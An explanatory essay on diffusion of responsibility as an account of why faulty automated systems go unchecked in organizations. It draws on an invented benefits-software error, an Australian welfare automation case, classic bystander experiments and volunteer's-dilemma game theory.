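# Diffusion of responsibility and unchecked automated systems in organizations

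## The claim that everyone assumed someone else had checked

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to feel less responsible for acting when others could act too. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), used the idea to explain why a witness to an emergency may fail to help when there are other witnesses. People now apply it to many other situations, often ones involving technology. After an automated system has done harm for months or years, the people who built it, bought it and worked with it often say they each assumed someone else had checked it.

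In what follows, a check is an act that could reveal that a system is faulty or unfit for its use. A signature on an acceptance form is not a check, though people easily mistake it for one.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a public agency pays income support to people on low wages. Under the law, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a claimant earns in a month. The agency buys software to calculate the amounts. Many claimants are paid weekly, so the software must convert weekly wages to monthly ones. It should multiply by 52 and divide by 12, but it multiplies by five, as if every month had five paydays. A cleaner who earns $200 a week has monthly earnings of about $867, but the software records $1,000, so her benefit is about $67 too low every month.

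The vendor's engineer could have run one weekly-paid claimant through the program and compared the result with a hand calculation. She took the wage rule from a specification the agency sent, assumed the agency's lawyers had read it, and expected the agency to test the program before using it.

The procurement officer could have asked for a trial run on a hundred old cases whose correct amounts the agency already knew. The vendor had stated that it had tested the software, but it had tested only that the program ran without crashing. The officer relied on that statement and expected the caseworkers to speak up if the amounts looked odd, so he signed the acceptance form.

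The caseworker could have found the error in ten minutes with the cleaner's payslips and a calculator. She believed that no agency would put such a system into use without testing it, and that the people who built it knew the rules better than she did.

### Assigned duty, felt duty and blame

Suppose the agency now holds an inquiry and asks who was responsible. The word can refer to the duty a person was assigned, the duty they feel, or the blame they receive afterwards.

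The legal philosopher Herbert Hart made similar distinctions with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, which Hart called role-responsibility. He got drunk every night, so he was not a responsible person, by which Hart meant someone disposed to take his duties seriously. After the ship sank, the courts held him responsible for the deaths. Felt duty is a little narrower than Hart's idea of a responsible person. Someone can be conscientious in general but feel no duty about a particular matter, and diffusion is a claim about such cases.

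In the benefits case, the three meanings can easily apply to different people. Suppose the agency's rules assign acceptance testing to the procurement officer. He doesn't feel responsible for it, because he thinks of testing as engineers' work and of his job as running a fair purchase on time. The caseworker's job description covers entering data and explaining decisions, not auditing software, but the cleaner's payment bothers her. She feels she ought to look into it, then has a busy week and forgets. When a newspaper takes up the story, the director reprimands the caseworker, because her name is on the letters. The procurement officer has moved to another department and hears nothing about it.

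An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, applies Hart's scheme to computing and warns that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability. That confusion matters here because much recent writing on AI uses "diffusion" in the blame sense. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework for how accountability for AI breaks down, uses it for the dilution of accountability among teams or along a supply chain until nobody can identify one answerable person. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, "diffused responsibility" means that each participant can plausibly point to another. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands. The current Stanford entry, also titled *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), explains that when several people contributed to an outcome, it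 is hard to determine who was responsible for what.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines diffusion of responsibility formally, without reference to what the people involved felt. It uses an example in which two factories pollute a river and kill the fish, which would have survived if either factory had held back. Both factories are therefore responsible, and a decision procedure that allows two agents to be responsible at once "admits diffusion of responsibility".

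None of this is evidence that people check less when others could check. An inquiry may fail to find a single culprit even though everyone involved felt fully responsible and tested carefully, or it may find one immediately even though each person left the testing to the others. Blame can still affect whether people act, because they anticipate it. Darley and Latané suggested that a bystander in a group may expect only a slight share of any punishment and so feel less pressure to act. But the blame people expect can differ a good deal from the blame they later receive, as the caseworker found out.

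### Peers and superiors, "will" and "has"

*Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) lists both diffusion and displacement of responsibility among the ways people who do harm avoid condemning themselves for it. If the caseworker thinks one of her forty colleagues would surely have noticed a wrong amount, she is diffusing responsibility among her peers. If she thinks management chose the system and her job is to apply it, she is displacing responsibility onto a superior or authority. Stanley Milgram's "agentic state", in which people see themselves as carrying out another's will, is one account of how displacement happens. The caseworker behaves the same way in both cases, but the remedies differ. Telling her that she alone handles weekly-paid claimants would end her reliance on colleagues but not her deference to management.

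Bandura adds that people can feel a strong duty to their superiors but no accountability for the effects of their actions. For example, a caseworker might meet every deadline without ever wondering whether the amounts are right.

Applying his account to software takes some care. Most of his examples are atrocities, where the people involved know about the harm or could easily see it, while someone who skips a check usually thinks there is no harm. He also counts the division of labor as a form of diffusion, because a small task seems harmless in itself and people attend to its details. Attention can narrow in this way without any belief about other checkers. The engineer may never have asked herself whether anyone would test the wage rule. If so, when she says "I assumed someone else had checked," she is reporting a thought she did not have at the time. The procurement officer's trust in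 the vendor also fits the account awkwardly, because the vendor is neither his peer nor his boss. He relies on it because it knows more about software than he does.

Each person's assumption also depended on when they worked. The engineer, who worked first, believed that someone would check, the caseworker, who came last, believed that someone had checked, and the officer, who worked between them, believed both. Darley and Latané had already separated the two ideas for emergencies. Onlookers share the pressure to step in, so each feels less of it. An onlooker who cannot see what the others are doing may also assume that one of them is already acting and that more help would be redundant or even a nuisance.

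The belief that someone else has checked can keep even a conscientious person from checking. Suppose the caseworker thinks that an untested system has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and that a proper test finds nine such faults in ten. If she believes the system has passed a proper test, she should put the chance of a remaining fault at 0.01 divided by 0.91, or about 1.1%. Her own check then seems worth roughly a ninth as much, and she may sensibly give the ten minutes to a claimant who needs help. Her sense of duty need not have weakened. She has reasoned well from a false belief, so showing her the empty test log would help much more than lecturing her on responsibility.

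The engineer cannot reason this way, because she believes nobody has tested the rule yet. She may have good reason to leave the testing to people who know the law better, but then she could at least tell them that she has not tested the rule herself.

### The explanation in six premises

Spelled out, the explanation makes six claims:

1. Each party believes that others can check the system or have checked it.
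2. That belief lowers the duty each party feels to check, or the value each sees in checking.
3. Each party therefore checks less, or less carefully.
4. The loss outweighs the gain from having several checkers.
5. What holds for strangers side by side also holds across roles, times and firms.
6. In real failures this was the cause, and not missing information, missing assignment or fear.

What people say after a failure is weak evidence, and it bears mainly on premise 1. People who face blame have a motive to say that they trusted others. Even a sincere belief that someone else had checked may have formed after the decision to do nothing. Darley and Latané wrote that a bystander can "rationalize his own inaction" by persuading himself that somebody else must be acting. If so, the inaction produced the belief, and premises 2 and 3 have the order of events backwards.

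Interviews about ordinary work avoid part of this problem because the interviewees aren't explaining a disaster. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, the staff who set priorities for a product, about generative AI. Some of them, usually at larger and more specialized organizations, linked their inaction to a belief that other teams were handling responsible use. One, whom the researchers call Peter, said a launch involved so many teams and so much bureaucracy that he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Peter mentioned only approval, and a product can receive many approvals without anyone testing it.

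It is unclear how common Peter's attitude is. Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product roles, but their list of difficulties did not include the belief that others were dealing with the matter. The most common answer, chosen by 77%, was a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like. Someone with that difficulty may feel responsible but not know what to do.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but premises 1 to 3 could all be true while the extra people still made the system safer. Darley and Latané give the formula in a footnote: if each of *n* people acts independently with probability *P*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. Suppose a lone checker would find the wage error 80% of the time. If the presence of others cuts each person's chance to 50%, three checkers together still find it 87.5% of the time. Each person's chance has to fall by almost half,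 to about 41.5%, before three checkers do no better than one. The assumption of independence favors the group, though. If all three people rely on the same statement from the vendor, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the group will lose its advantage sooner.

In premise 5, the strangers in bystander research face the same event at the same moment, with about the same information. The engineer, the officer and the caseworker, however, work months apart under different employers, and each can see things the others cannot. Distance may also weaken a person's sense of duty, even when no one else could check. The current Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that designers of automated decision systems rarely see how the decisions affect individuals, and that such remoteness can reduce the responsibility a person feels. An engineer who was the only possible checker might still feel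 little duty toward a cleaner she will never meet.

Premise 6 is the hardest to establish, because the same three people could have missed the same checks for other reasons. Perhaps the agency never sent the engineer the text of the law. Perhaps no one had the job of testing the wage rule, and each person did what the agency or the vendor had asked. The caseworker may have spotted the error and kept quiet because her manager punishes complaints, or she may have trusted a computer's figure over her own arithmetic, a tendency called automation bias. In each case, all three could still tell the inquiry that they assumed someone else had checked. A useful test is to ask what each would have done on learning that nobody else had checked. The caseworker's belief about the others made the difference if she would then have checked the figure herself, but not if she had no payslips to work from or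 was afraid of the answer.

Something close to the invented case happened in Australia, and it shows how hard that test is to apply from the outside. Until April 2022, officials had to impose a penalty on job seekers who persistently missed their obligations if they found no reasonable excuse. A change in the law then let officials choose whether to cancel these job seekers' income support. Nobody changed the computer system to match, so it went on cancelling payments automatically, and 964 people lost their income support, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The employment department, which made the policy, and the agency that delivered the payments both ran quality checks, but neither found the error. Outside lawyers advising on a different matter raised it in September 2023.

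Part of the story fits premise 1. As iTnews reported in *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, people had wrongly assumed that the part of the department that drafted the law also knew how the automated system worked. But this was a mistake about what colleagues knew, and missing information explains it at least as well as a weakened sense of duty. The Ombudsman also found too little consultation between policy and operational staff, and recommended giving staff a guide to their roles, including who is responsible for making sure that automated systems comply with the law. That suggests this responsibility had not been clearly assigned. The department also took almost ten months to pause the cancellations after the lawyers had raised the problem, and a belief that someone else had already checked the system can't explain that delay.

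## The bystander effect and its causes

The evidence for premises 2 and 3 comes mostly from experiments on emergencies. People in these experiments were less likely to help when others were present or seemed to be, which psychologists call the bystander effect. The research began after a newspaper's account of a murder in New York.

### The murder of Kitty Genovese

Early on March 13, 1964, Winston Moseley attacked and killed Kitty Genovese near her home in Kew Gardens, Queens. Two weeks later the New York Times reported on its front page that 38 citizens had "watched a killer stalk and stab a woman in three separate attacks", and that nobody called the police until she was dead. Commentators blamed moral decay and the alienation of city life. Darley and Latané suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the reason nobody had helped. Each witness could see lights and figures in other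 windows and so knew that others were watching, but could not tell what they were doing about it.

The newspaper got the story badly wrong. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) examined the trial transcripts and found three eyewitnesses, none of whom reported seeing the stabbing. One of them, Irene Frost, saw Genovese and her attacker, Moseley, "standing close together, not fighting or anything" and went back to bed. Another, Robert Mozer, shouted and frightened Moseley away, after which Genovese got up and walked unsteadily around the corner. The second attack was in a stairwell, where only one of the known witnesses could have seen it. An assistant district attorney on the case remembered about half a dozen usable eyewitnesses, though he believed that many more people had heard screams.

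In its 2016 obituary of Moseley, which The Bend Bulletin ran as *His killing of Genovese shocked the nation* (2016), the Times conceded that its 1964 article "grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived". Two people did call the police, and many who heard something took it for a quarrel between lovers or drunks.

Manning and colleagues point out that the experiments don't depend on the story that prompted them. But the correction changes what the case illustrates. Frost didn't know there was a stabbing, so she wasn't leaving it to her neighbors to respond. A caseworker who glances at a benefit amount that is $67 too low and sees nothing odd is in much the same position, and diffusion of responsibility would be the wrong term for her failure to catch the error.

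### The seizure experiment

For their 1968 experiment, Darley and Latané recruited students at New York University to talk about the personal problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to keep everyone anonymous. The experimenter said he would not listen in, for the same reason. All the other voices were actually recordings, and his real reason for saying he would not listen was to remove the one person who was obviously in charge.

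The voices took turns of about two minutes. One young man mentioned, with embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. In his second turn, he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and said he was going to die. The sound stopped 125 seconds after the turn began.

A switch supposedly kept every microphone off except the speaker's, so the student could hear only the victim. She couldn't tell whether anyone else had gone for help or sounded alarmed, and the others couldn't observe her. The main variable was how many other people she believed were listening.

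Of the 13 students who thought they were the only listener, 11 (85%) left their rooms to report the seizure before the victim's voice cut off. So did 62% of the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and 4 of the 13 (31%) who thought four others were. The average response time rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166. Every student in the first condition eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those in the last did. The groups were small enough that two more reports by that point in the last condition would have raised its rate from 31% to 46%.

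Indifference doesn't seem to explain why some students didn't go for help. When the experimenter came in to end the session, many of them had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still deciding whether to help. Questionnaires on alienation, authoritarianism and similar traits did not predict who would help.

One variation bears on the caseworker's belief that the people who built the software know the rules better than she does. Five students heard that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. If people hold back in favor of someone more competent, these students should have been slow to act, but all five reported the seizure in time. The sample was small, though, and reporting the seizure took no medical skill, since the students only had to walk down a corridor and find the experimenter.

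The experiment supports premise 3 more directly than premise 2. Darley and Latané measured what people did and inferred the weaker sense of duty from it. Afterwards they gave the students a list of thoughts that might have crossed their minds, and the answers did not differ significantly between conditions. Students who had believed that others were listening said they had been aware of them but that this had not affected their own behavior, although the response rates suggest it had. After a technology failure, people tend to say the opposite, that they held back because of the others, and there is no obvious reason to think they can judge this any better.

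Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) explain the same behavior differently. They argue that other bystanders add to a person's distress, and that some people, depending on their personality, then freeze or avoid the situation by reflex. The trembling hands fit this explanation well. If it is right, the seizure experiment is less relevant to office work than it appears, because office tasks such as handling a benefit letter seldom frighten anyone.

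### The smoke-filled room

In another 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire alone, with two confederates who worked for the researchers, or in groups of three real participants. Unlike the students in the seizure experiment, those with company could see one another. As they wrote, smoke began to drift into the room through a vent in the wall. The confederates noticed the smoke and carried on writing. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror and stopped the experiment after six minutes, when the smoke was thick enough to obscure vision.

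Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with the two confederates. Somebody reported it in three of the eight groups (38%) made up of three real participants.

Students who were alone typically noticed the smoke within five seconds, while those with others took about twenty. Latané and Darley attributed this to manners, because it is rude to stare around a room full of strangers. Another possible explanation, from an online textbook by CNM, a community college in New Mexico, is that people unconsciously count on others to keep watch.

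Students who stayed in their seats thought there was no fire, not that somebody else should deal with one. Some attributed the smoke to a leaking air conditioner. If they had believed the building was burning, leaving the matter to others would have been a strange choice, because they would have been in danger themselves. The better explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person reads the others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. People who are unsure try to look calm while they work out whether to worry, and each mistakes the others' calm for knowledge that there is no danger.

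### Five steps from noticing to acting

Latané and Darley later divided helping into five steps, which EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* summarizes. A bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, decide that she is responsible for acting, choose a form of help, and carry it out. If she stops before the last step, she does not help the victim.

Suppose the caseworker opens the cleaner's case. The program shows monthly earnings of $1,000, which she may not notice is wrong because it looks like the correct figures around it. If she does notice, she could put it down to a month with five weekly paydays, which happens about four times a year. Her colleagues have been sending similar letters all week without comment, which seems to confirm that the figure is right, although some of them may be relying on her silence in the same way.

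If the caseworker still thinks the benefit figure is wrong, she has to decide that it is up to her to act, when she is one of forty caseworkers. Then she has to know whether to recalculate the benefit by hand, write to her manager or ring the vendor, and perhaps nobody has ever told her which. Even with a plan, she has to raise the matter in front of people who may know of a rule she has forgotten.

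She must pass all five steps to act, so her chance of acting is lower than her chance of passing any one step. If she has an 80% chance of passing each step once she reaches it, she will act 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Removing diffusion of responsibility entirely would raise the third step to 100% and the total to 41% (0.8⁴). These numbers are invented, but they show how an agency could remove diffusion and still miss most of its errors.

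The two beliefs from the benefits case also fit the model. If the caseworker believes that someone has already tested the software, she has a reason to think the figure is right, so she stops at the second step and never asks whose job it is to query it. The engineer's belief that someone will test the wage rule later affects the third step, since she can know that the rule needs testing and still not see it as her task.

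### Separating the causes

Latané and Darley added a third way in which other people can hold a bystander back, the fear of being judged, which they called audience inhibition. Someone who treats a harmless event as an emergency looks foolish, and more so when people are watching. This fear acts mainly at the last step, when the bystander has to do something that others can see.

The seizure experiment comes close to isolating diffusion of responsibility. The other listeners couldn't watch the student and gave her no cues about how serious the situation was. Students worried about overreacting and spoiling the experiment, but they worried about this regardless of the number of listeners. The smoke experiment shows pluralistic ignorance but doesn't isolate it, because a student who reported the smoke had to do so in front of two others, and he could also have left the reporting to them.

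In an experiment published in 1976, Latané and Darley used cameras and monitors to separate the causes of the bystander effect. Participants in separate rooms saw the experimenter apparently receive a severe electric shock. Some believed they were the only witness. Others knew there was a second witness, but neither could see the other, so only diffusion of responsibility could discourage them from helping. In another condition, participants could see the second witness without being seen, which added pluralistic ignorance. In another, the second witness could see them but they could not see him, which added the fear of being judged. Participants helped most when they were alone and least when both witnesses could see each other, so each cause seems to contribute to the effect.

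A recent experiment tested the bystander effect without ambiguity or an audience. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Gratitude makes people more helpful, but it doesn’t overcome the bystander effect*, Ryuji Oguni, Yukari Jessica Tham and Chikara Ishii gave 867 people in Japan ten points each, worth real money. Each person could keep all ten or give five to someone who had none. There were one, three or five potential givers, and everyone knew that one gift was enough. Any further gifts would be wasted, but the givers would still lose their points. People chose in private, without learning what the others had done. They became steadily less likely to give as the number of potential givers rose.

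Nobody in this experiment could have misread the situation or feared an audience. The remaining explanations for not giving are diffusion of responsibility and calculation, since a gift is wasted if somebody else has already made it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and a person in one can hold back without feeling any less responsible.

The researchers had also asked some participants to write about a time when they felt thankful for someone's help. These people gave more often than those who wrote about their morning routine, but a larger group reduced their giving just as much. Oguni told Dolan that workplaces should combine gratitude with clearly defined individual roles. An agency could follow that advice by making one named caseworker responsible for weekly-paid claims, though she might still say nothing if the whole office seemed content with the figures.

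### The size of the effect

The bystander effect is well established, but it is smaller on average than the seizure experiment suggests. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review in which Latané and Steve Nida collected 56 comparisons. People who were alone helped more often in 48 of them. Overall, about 75% of people who were alone helped, compared with less than 53% of people in groups.

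In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average (*g* = −0.35). If 75% of people help when alone, a standard conversion using odds implies that roughly 61% would help when others are present. That drop of about 14 percentage points is much smaller than the 54-point drop in the seizure experiment.

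An average over such different situations is only a rough guide to any one of them. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect when people saw the situation as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when stepping in risked physical harm. They argue this is because people recognize a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, become more alarmed, and so help more.

An earlier experiment by Fischer's team shows how large that difference can be. According to Jarrett (2005), in *The bystander phenomenon revisited*, 86 participants thought they were observing how men and women flirt, until the man began to harass the woman. When he was slightly built and the danger seemed low, 50% of those alone tried to help, compared with 6% of those with another bystander. When he was large and threatening, the rates were 44% and 40%. Each of the four groups had only about twenty people,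 so the 6% is probably one person. Fischer and Greitemeyer (2013), in *The Positive Bystander Effect*, even found that passive bystanders made people more likely to help when helping could have serious consequences for the helper.

Two findings of the meta-analysis have opposite implications for offices. Fischer and colleagues found a stronger bystander effect when the risks of intervening aren't physical, and a caseworker who queries the software risks embarrassment or an annoyed manager, not injury. But they found a weaker effect among people who knew one another, as she and her colleagues do.

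Whether a bystander helps also depends on who the other bystanders are, not just how many there are. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a study by Mark Levine and Simon Crowther in which participants watched footage of a man attacking a woman. Women said they would be more likely to step in if they were with other women, and less likely if they were with men.

### Whether anybody helps

These rates describe what one person does, but the cleaner needs only one person to find the error. A larger group can make up for a lower chance that each member helps. By the formula given earlier, the victim in the seizure study has about the same chance of getting help before the voice cuts off at all three group sizes: 85% with one listener who has an 85% chance of reporting, 86% with two listeners at 62% each, and 84% with five at 31% each.

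The victim would have waited longer for help from a group than from a lone listener. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds he had about a 50% chance of having been helped by a lone listener, and no chance of having been helped by a group of five.

In the smoke experiment, somebody reported the smoke in 38% of the three-person groups, about half the rate for students sitting alone. If each person in a group had behaved like a student alone, somebody would have reported it in 98% of the groups.

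| Experiment | Could people see one another? | One person alone | At least one person in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure, two listeners | No | 85% | 86% (calculated) |
| Seizure, five listeners | No | 85% | 84% (calculated) |
| Smoke, three people | Yes | 75% | 38% (observed) |

Premise 4, that the loss outweighs the gain from having several checkers, therefore holds for the smoke, but for the seizure it holds only in the first minute. The likely reason is that people who can see one another can also mislead one another. David Stalder's 2008 reanalysis of the older experiments is consistent with this. According to *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, it found that someone was more likely to help in larger groups when the bystanders were separated but knew of one another. In the benefits case, the engineer, the officer and the caseworker never meet, so they resemble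 the listeners on the intercom, while forty caseworkers in one office are more like the students in the smoky room.

Philpot and colleagues collected 219 surveillance videos of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of the videos, at least one bystander did something to calm the conflict or help a victim, such as holding an aggressor back. The odds that somebody would step in rose by a factor of 1.1 with each additional bystander.

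This does not refute the bystander effect, as the researchers say, because they did not compare people in groups with people alone. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, so most bystanders did nothing even though most conflicts drew some help. If 16 people each have an independent 14% chance of acting, at least one will act about 91% of the time. A victim with only one bystander, who has a 50% chance of acting, is much less likely to get help, even though that bystander is much more likely to act than any one of the 16.

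The 90.9% figure may be a little high, since a calming gesture with open hands was enough to count. But the videos had no sound, so the researchers missed anyone who helped only by shouting. A bigger problem for the comparison with software is that people watching a fight can easily see that something is wrong, while sixteen people looking at the cleaner's benefit may all see an ordinary number.

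### From emergencies to a doubtful figure

The bystander effect is strongest when a situation is ambiguous and nobody is in visible danger, as with a doubtful output from a computer. Although a street attack inspired the experiments, they fit the caseworker's situation better in these respects.

The timing is less similar. A seizure is over in minutes, whereas the cleaner's payment is wrong every month, so each letter gives the caseworker another chance to notice, though she may still miss the error. In the seizure experiment, nobody who hadn't reported the emergency within three minutes ever did, and if the payment looked acceptable to the caseworker in March, it will probably look normal to her by June.

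The participants in these experiments also had no assigned duty to act. They were students who had come to fill in a questionnaire or talk about college. The caseworker's position is fairly similar, because auditing software is not part of her job. The procurement officer's position is much less similar if the agency's rules assign acceptance testing to him. A student who leaves four other listeners to respond to a stranger's seizure is not neglecting an assigned task, so her behavior is poor evidence of how readily the officer would neglect his.

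## Shared decisions and the sense of responsibility

Darley and Latané only inferred that their bystanders felt a weaker duty to act. Other researchers have since studied what people think and feel before they hold back. A person who believes that others could check a system may reason that her own check is probably unnecessary. She may also feel less responsible for the outcome without reasoning about it. Economists have mostly studied the reasoning, using games played for money, while neuroscientists have studied the feeling, using ratings and recordings of brain activity.

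### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann published the standard version of the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Each of *N* people receives a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts loses a smaller amount *c*, even if somebody else acts too. They all choose at the same time, without talking to each other.

Suppose six caseworkers have heard that the amounts for weekly-paid claimants look odd. One of them could check in 10 minutes. If nobody checks, each of them will later lose 50 minutes to complaints and corrections. A caseworker with no colleagues would check, because it would save her 40 minutes overall. But with six caseworkers, each would rather one of the others did it.

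The problem disappears if everyone knows that one particular caseworker will check. She has a reason to do it, because nobody else will, and the others have no reason to repeat it. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only her own choice. There are six of these equilibria, one for each caseworker. The caseworkers can't settle on one without talking, but their manager can choose one by naming who will check.

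If nobody names anyone and all six are in the same position, the remaining solution is for each to check with the same probability *p*. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, derives it by comparing the two options. Acting gives a person *b* − *c* for certain. Holding back gives her *b* if at least one of the other *N* − 1 people acts, and nothing otherwise. If one option were worth more, she would take it every time, so she leaves the matter to chance only when they are worth the same:

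*b* − *c* = *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)]

Dividing by *b* and rearranging gives (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*b*, and therefore

*p* = 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1))

The probability that none of the *N* people acts is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)). For the caseworkers, *c*/*b* is 10/50, or 0.2.

| Number of caseworkers | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
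|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 6 | 28% | 14.5% |
| 40 | 4% | 19% |

Each caseworker checks less often in a larger group, which is the bystander effect. More surprisingly, the chance that nobody checks goes up. A caseworker is indifferent between checking and holding back only when there is a 20% chance that all her colleagues will hold back, however many colleagues she has. The chance that nobody checks is therefore 20% times her own chance of holding back. As the group grows, her chance of holding back rises toward 100%, so the chance that nobody checks approaches 20%.

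If people behaved like this, premise 4 would be true in its strongest form, because one caseworker would always do better than several. Premise 2 would also be true, but only the part about the value each person sees in checking.

The model applies only if *b* is larger than *c*, which isn't obvious in the benefits case because most of the harm falls on the cleaner. If the cleaner's complaints never reach the caseworker, and the caseworker's conscience doesn't make up the difference, the check may be worth less to the caseworker than the ten minutes it takes. She would then skip it even if she were the only person who could do it, so her beliefs about her colleagues would be irrelevant.

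The players also know that a check is needed and that nobody has done it yet. This fits an office where people share a doubt about the figures, but not the procurement officer, who thinks the vendor has already tested the software.

### How people play the game

Real players are more willing to act than the equilibrium predicts, especially in large groups. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had groups of two to twelve people play the game repeatedly. As predicted, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But contrary to the prediction, larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer.

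Goeree and colleagues explain this by adding random noise to the model. People usually choose the better option but sometimes don't, for reasons an observer can't see. A little noise makes a big difference in a large group. In the equilibrium without noise, each of forty caseworkers checks 4% of the time, which leaves a 19% chance that nobody checks. If noise raises that rate to 10%, the chance drops to 1.5%.

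Kopányi-Peuker ran the game once with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10, and volunteering cost €5 for some groups and €8 for others. The predictions here come from the formula above.

| Group size | Cost €5: predicted | Cost €5: observed | Cost €8: predicted | Cost €8: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
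| 39 | 2% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About 100 | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

Volunteering did not fall steadily as the groups grew. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, and the largest groups had about twenty, who each paid for something that one of them could have bought for everybody. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, though people in them chose independently.

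The groups of three did much worse. A third of them had no volunteer when volunteering cost €5, and 59% had none when it cost €8. This is a little discouraging for the benefits case, where only three people handle the system between the specification and the letter to the cleaner. An organization with forty potential checkers may be safer than one with three, even if each of the forty is less inclined to check.

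*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports an experiment in a real workplace, where team size had no effect on whether people volunteered. The researchers hired more than 2,000 people through an online job platform to rate comments for hate speech. After 30 comments, each worker learned that the team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 to ensure data quality. If anyone volunteered, everyone on the team got a €0.90 bonus.

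Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered to do the extra ratings, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Workers had noticed the size of their team, since about 93% could recall it afterwards. They also responded to the incentive, as 68% volunteered when their bonus depended only on themselves, compared with 27% when there was no bonus. Having teammates therefore reduced volunteering by about 15 percentage points at all three team sizes.

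Even with this reduction, a team was more likely than a lone worker to include a volunteer. If about half of the workers volunteer, a team of three will have no volunteer roughly one time in ten, while workers on their own declined about three times in ten. Premise 4 therefore fails in the experiment that most closely resembles a request for a check. However, the researchers counted only offers to do the work and did not measure how carefully the volunteers did it.

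The workers' beliefs are harder to reconcile with premise 2. Hillenbrand and colleagues asked each worker how likely it was that at least one teammate would volunteer. Workers who were more confident of this were more willing to volunteer themselves, by about half a percentage point for every point of confidence. If premise 2 held, they should have been less willing, because they could expect the bonus anyway. The researchers suggest that people didn't want to seem lazy, to themselves or to their employer, if they thought others were doing their part. Willing workers may also have assumed that other people were like them.

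The researchers suspect that team size made no difference because the work seemed worth doing for its own sake, and they tested this with another 338 people. When they stressed that the ratings would be used in research, 73% volunteered in teams of 3 and 64% in teams of 30, a difference small enough to be chance. When they said that nobody would use the extra ratings, 72% and 55% volunteered, a statistically significant difference. But with about 85 people in each condition, drops of 9 and 17 points are too close to show that the stated purpose changed the effect of team size.

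### Knowing what the others know

Everything so far assumes that all the players know somebody has to act, and know that the others know it too. Thomas, De Freitas and colleagues (2016) varied this assumption in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect*. Jarrett (2016) describes the set-up in *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility*. More than 2,000 people recruited online played for real money. They imagined renting market stalls that earned them $1 a day. Sometimes the market's manager needed help from one merchant, who would lose half a day's earnings by helping. If nobody helped, he would fine every merchant $1.

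In one condition, the manager asked for help over a loudspeaker, so everyone knew about the request, everyone knew that everyone knew, and so on. Philosophers and game theorists call this common knowledge. As in the classic experiments, people in this condition helped less often in groups of five than in groups of two. In the other conditions, a messenger told people privately, and the researchers varied what each participant knew about what the others knew.

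Suppose there are two merchants, Ann and Ben.

- Ann knows that help is needed and believes that Ben doesn't. She should help, because he can't.
- Ann knows that Ben knows, but she also knows that he thinks she is unaware. Ben will feel that it is up to him, so she can leave it to him.
- Ann knows that Ben knows that she knows, but Ben thinks she believes he is unaware. He will expect her to help and will hold back himself, so she should help after all.

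The participants' choices alternated as the layers of knowledge increased. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the bystander effect may come from strategic calculation as well as diffusion of responsibility.

A defender of diffusion could accept the first case, since someone who doesn't know about a problem isn't available to deal with it. The third case is harder for them to explain. Ben knows that help is needed and could provide it, so Ann should feel less responsible, but people in her position became more willing to help. Their willingness seems to depend on whether the other person is likely to act. However, the participants had time to think and the researchers told them who knew what, whereas people in an office usually have to guess what others know.

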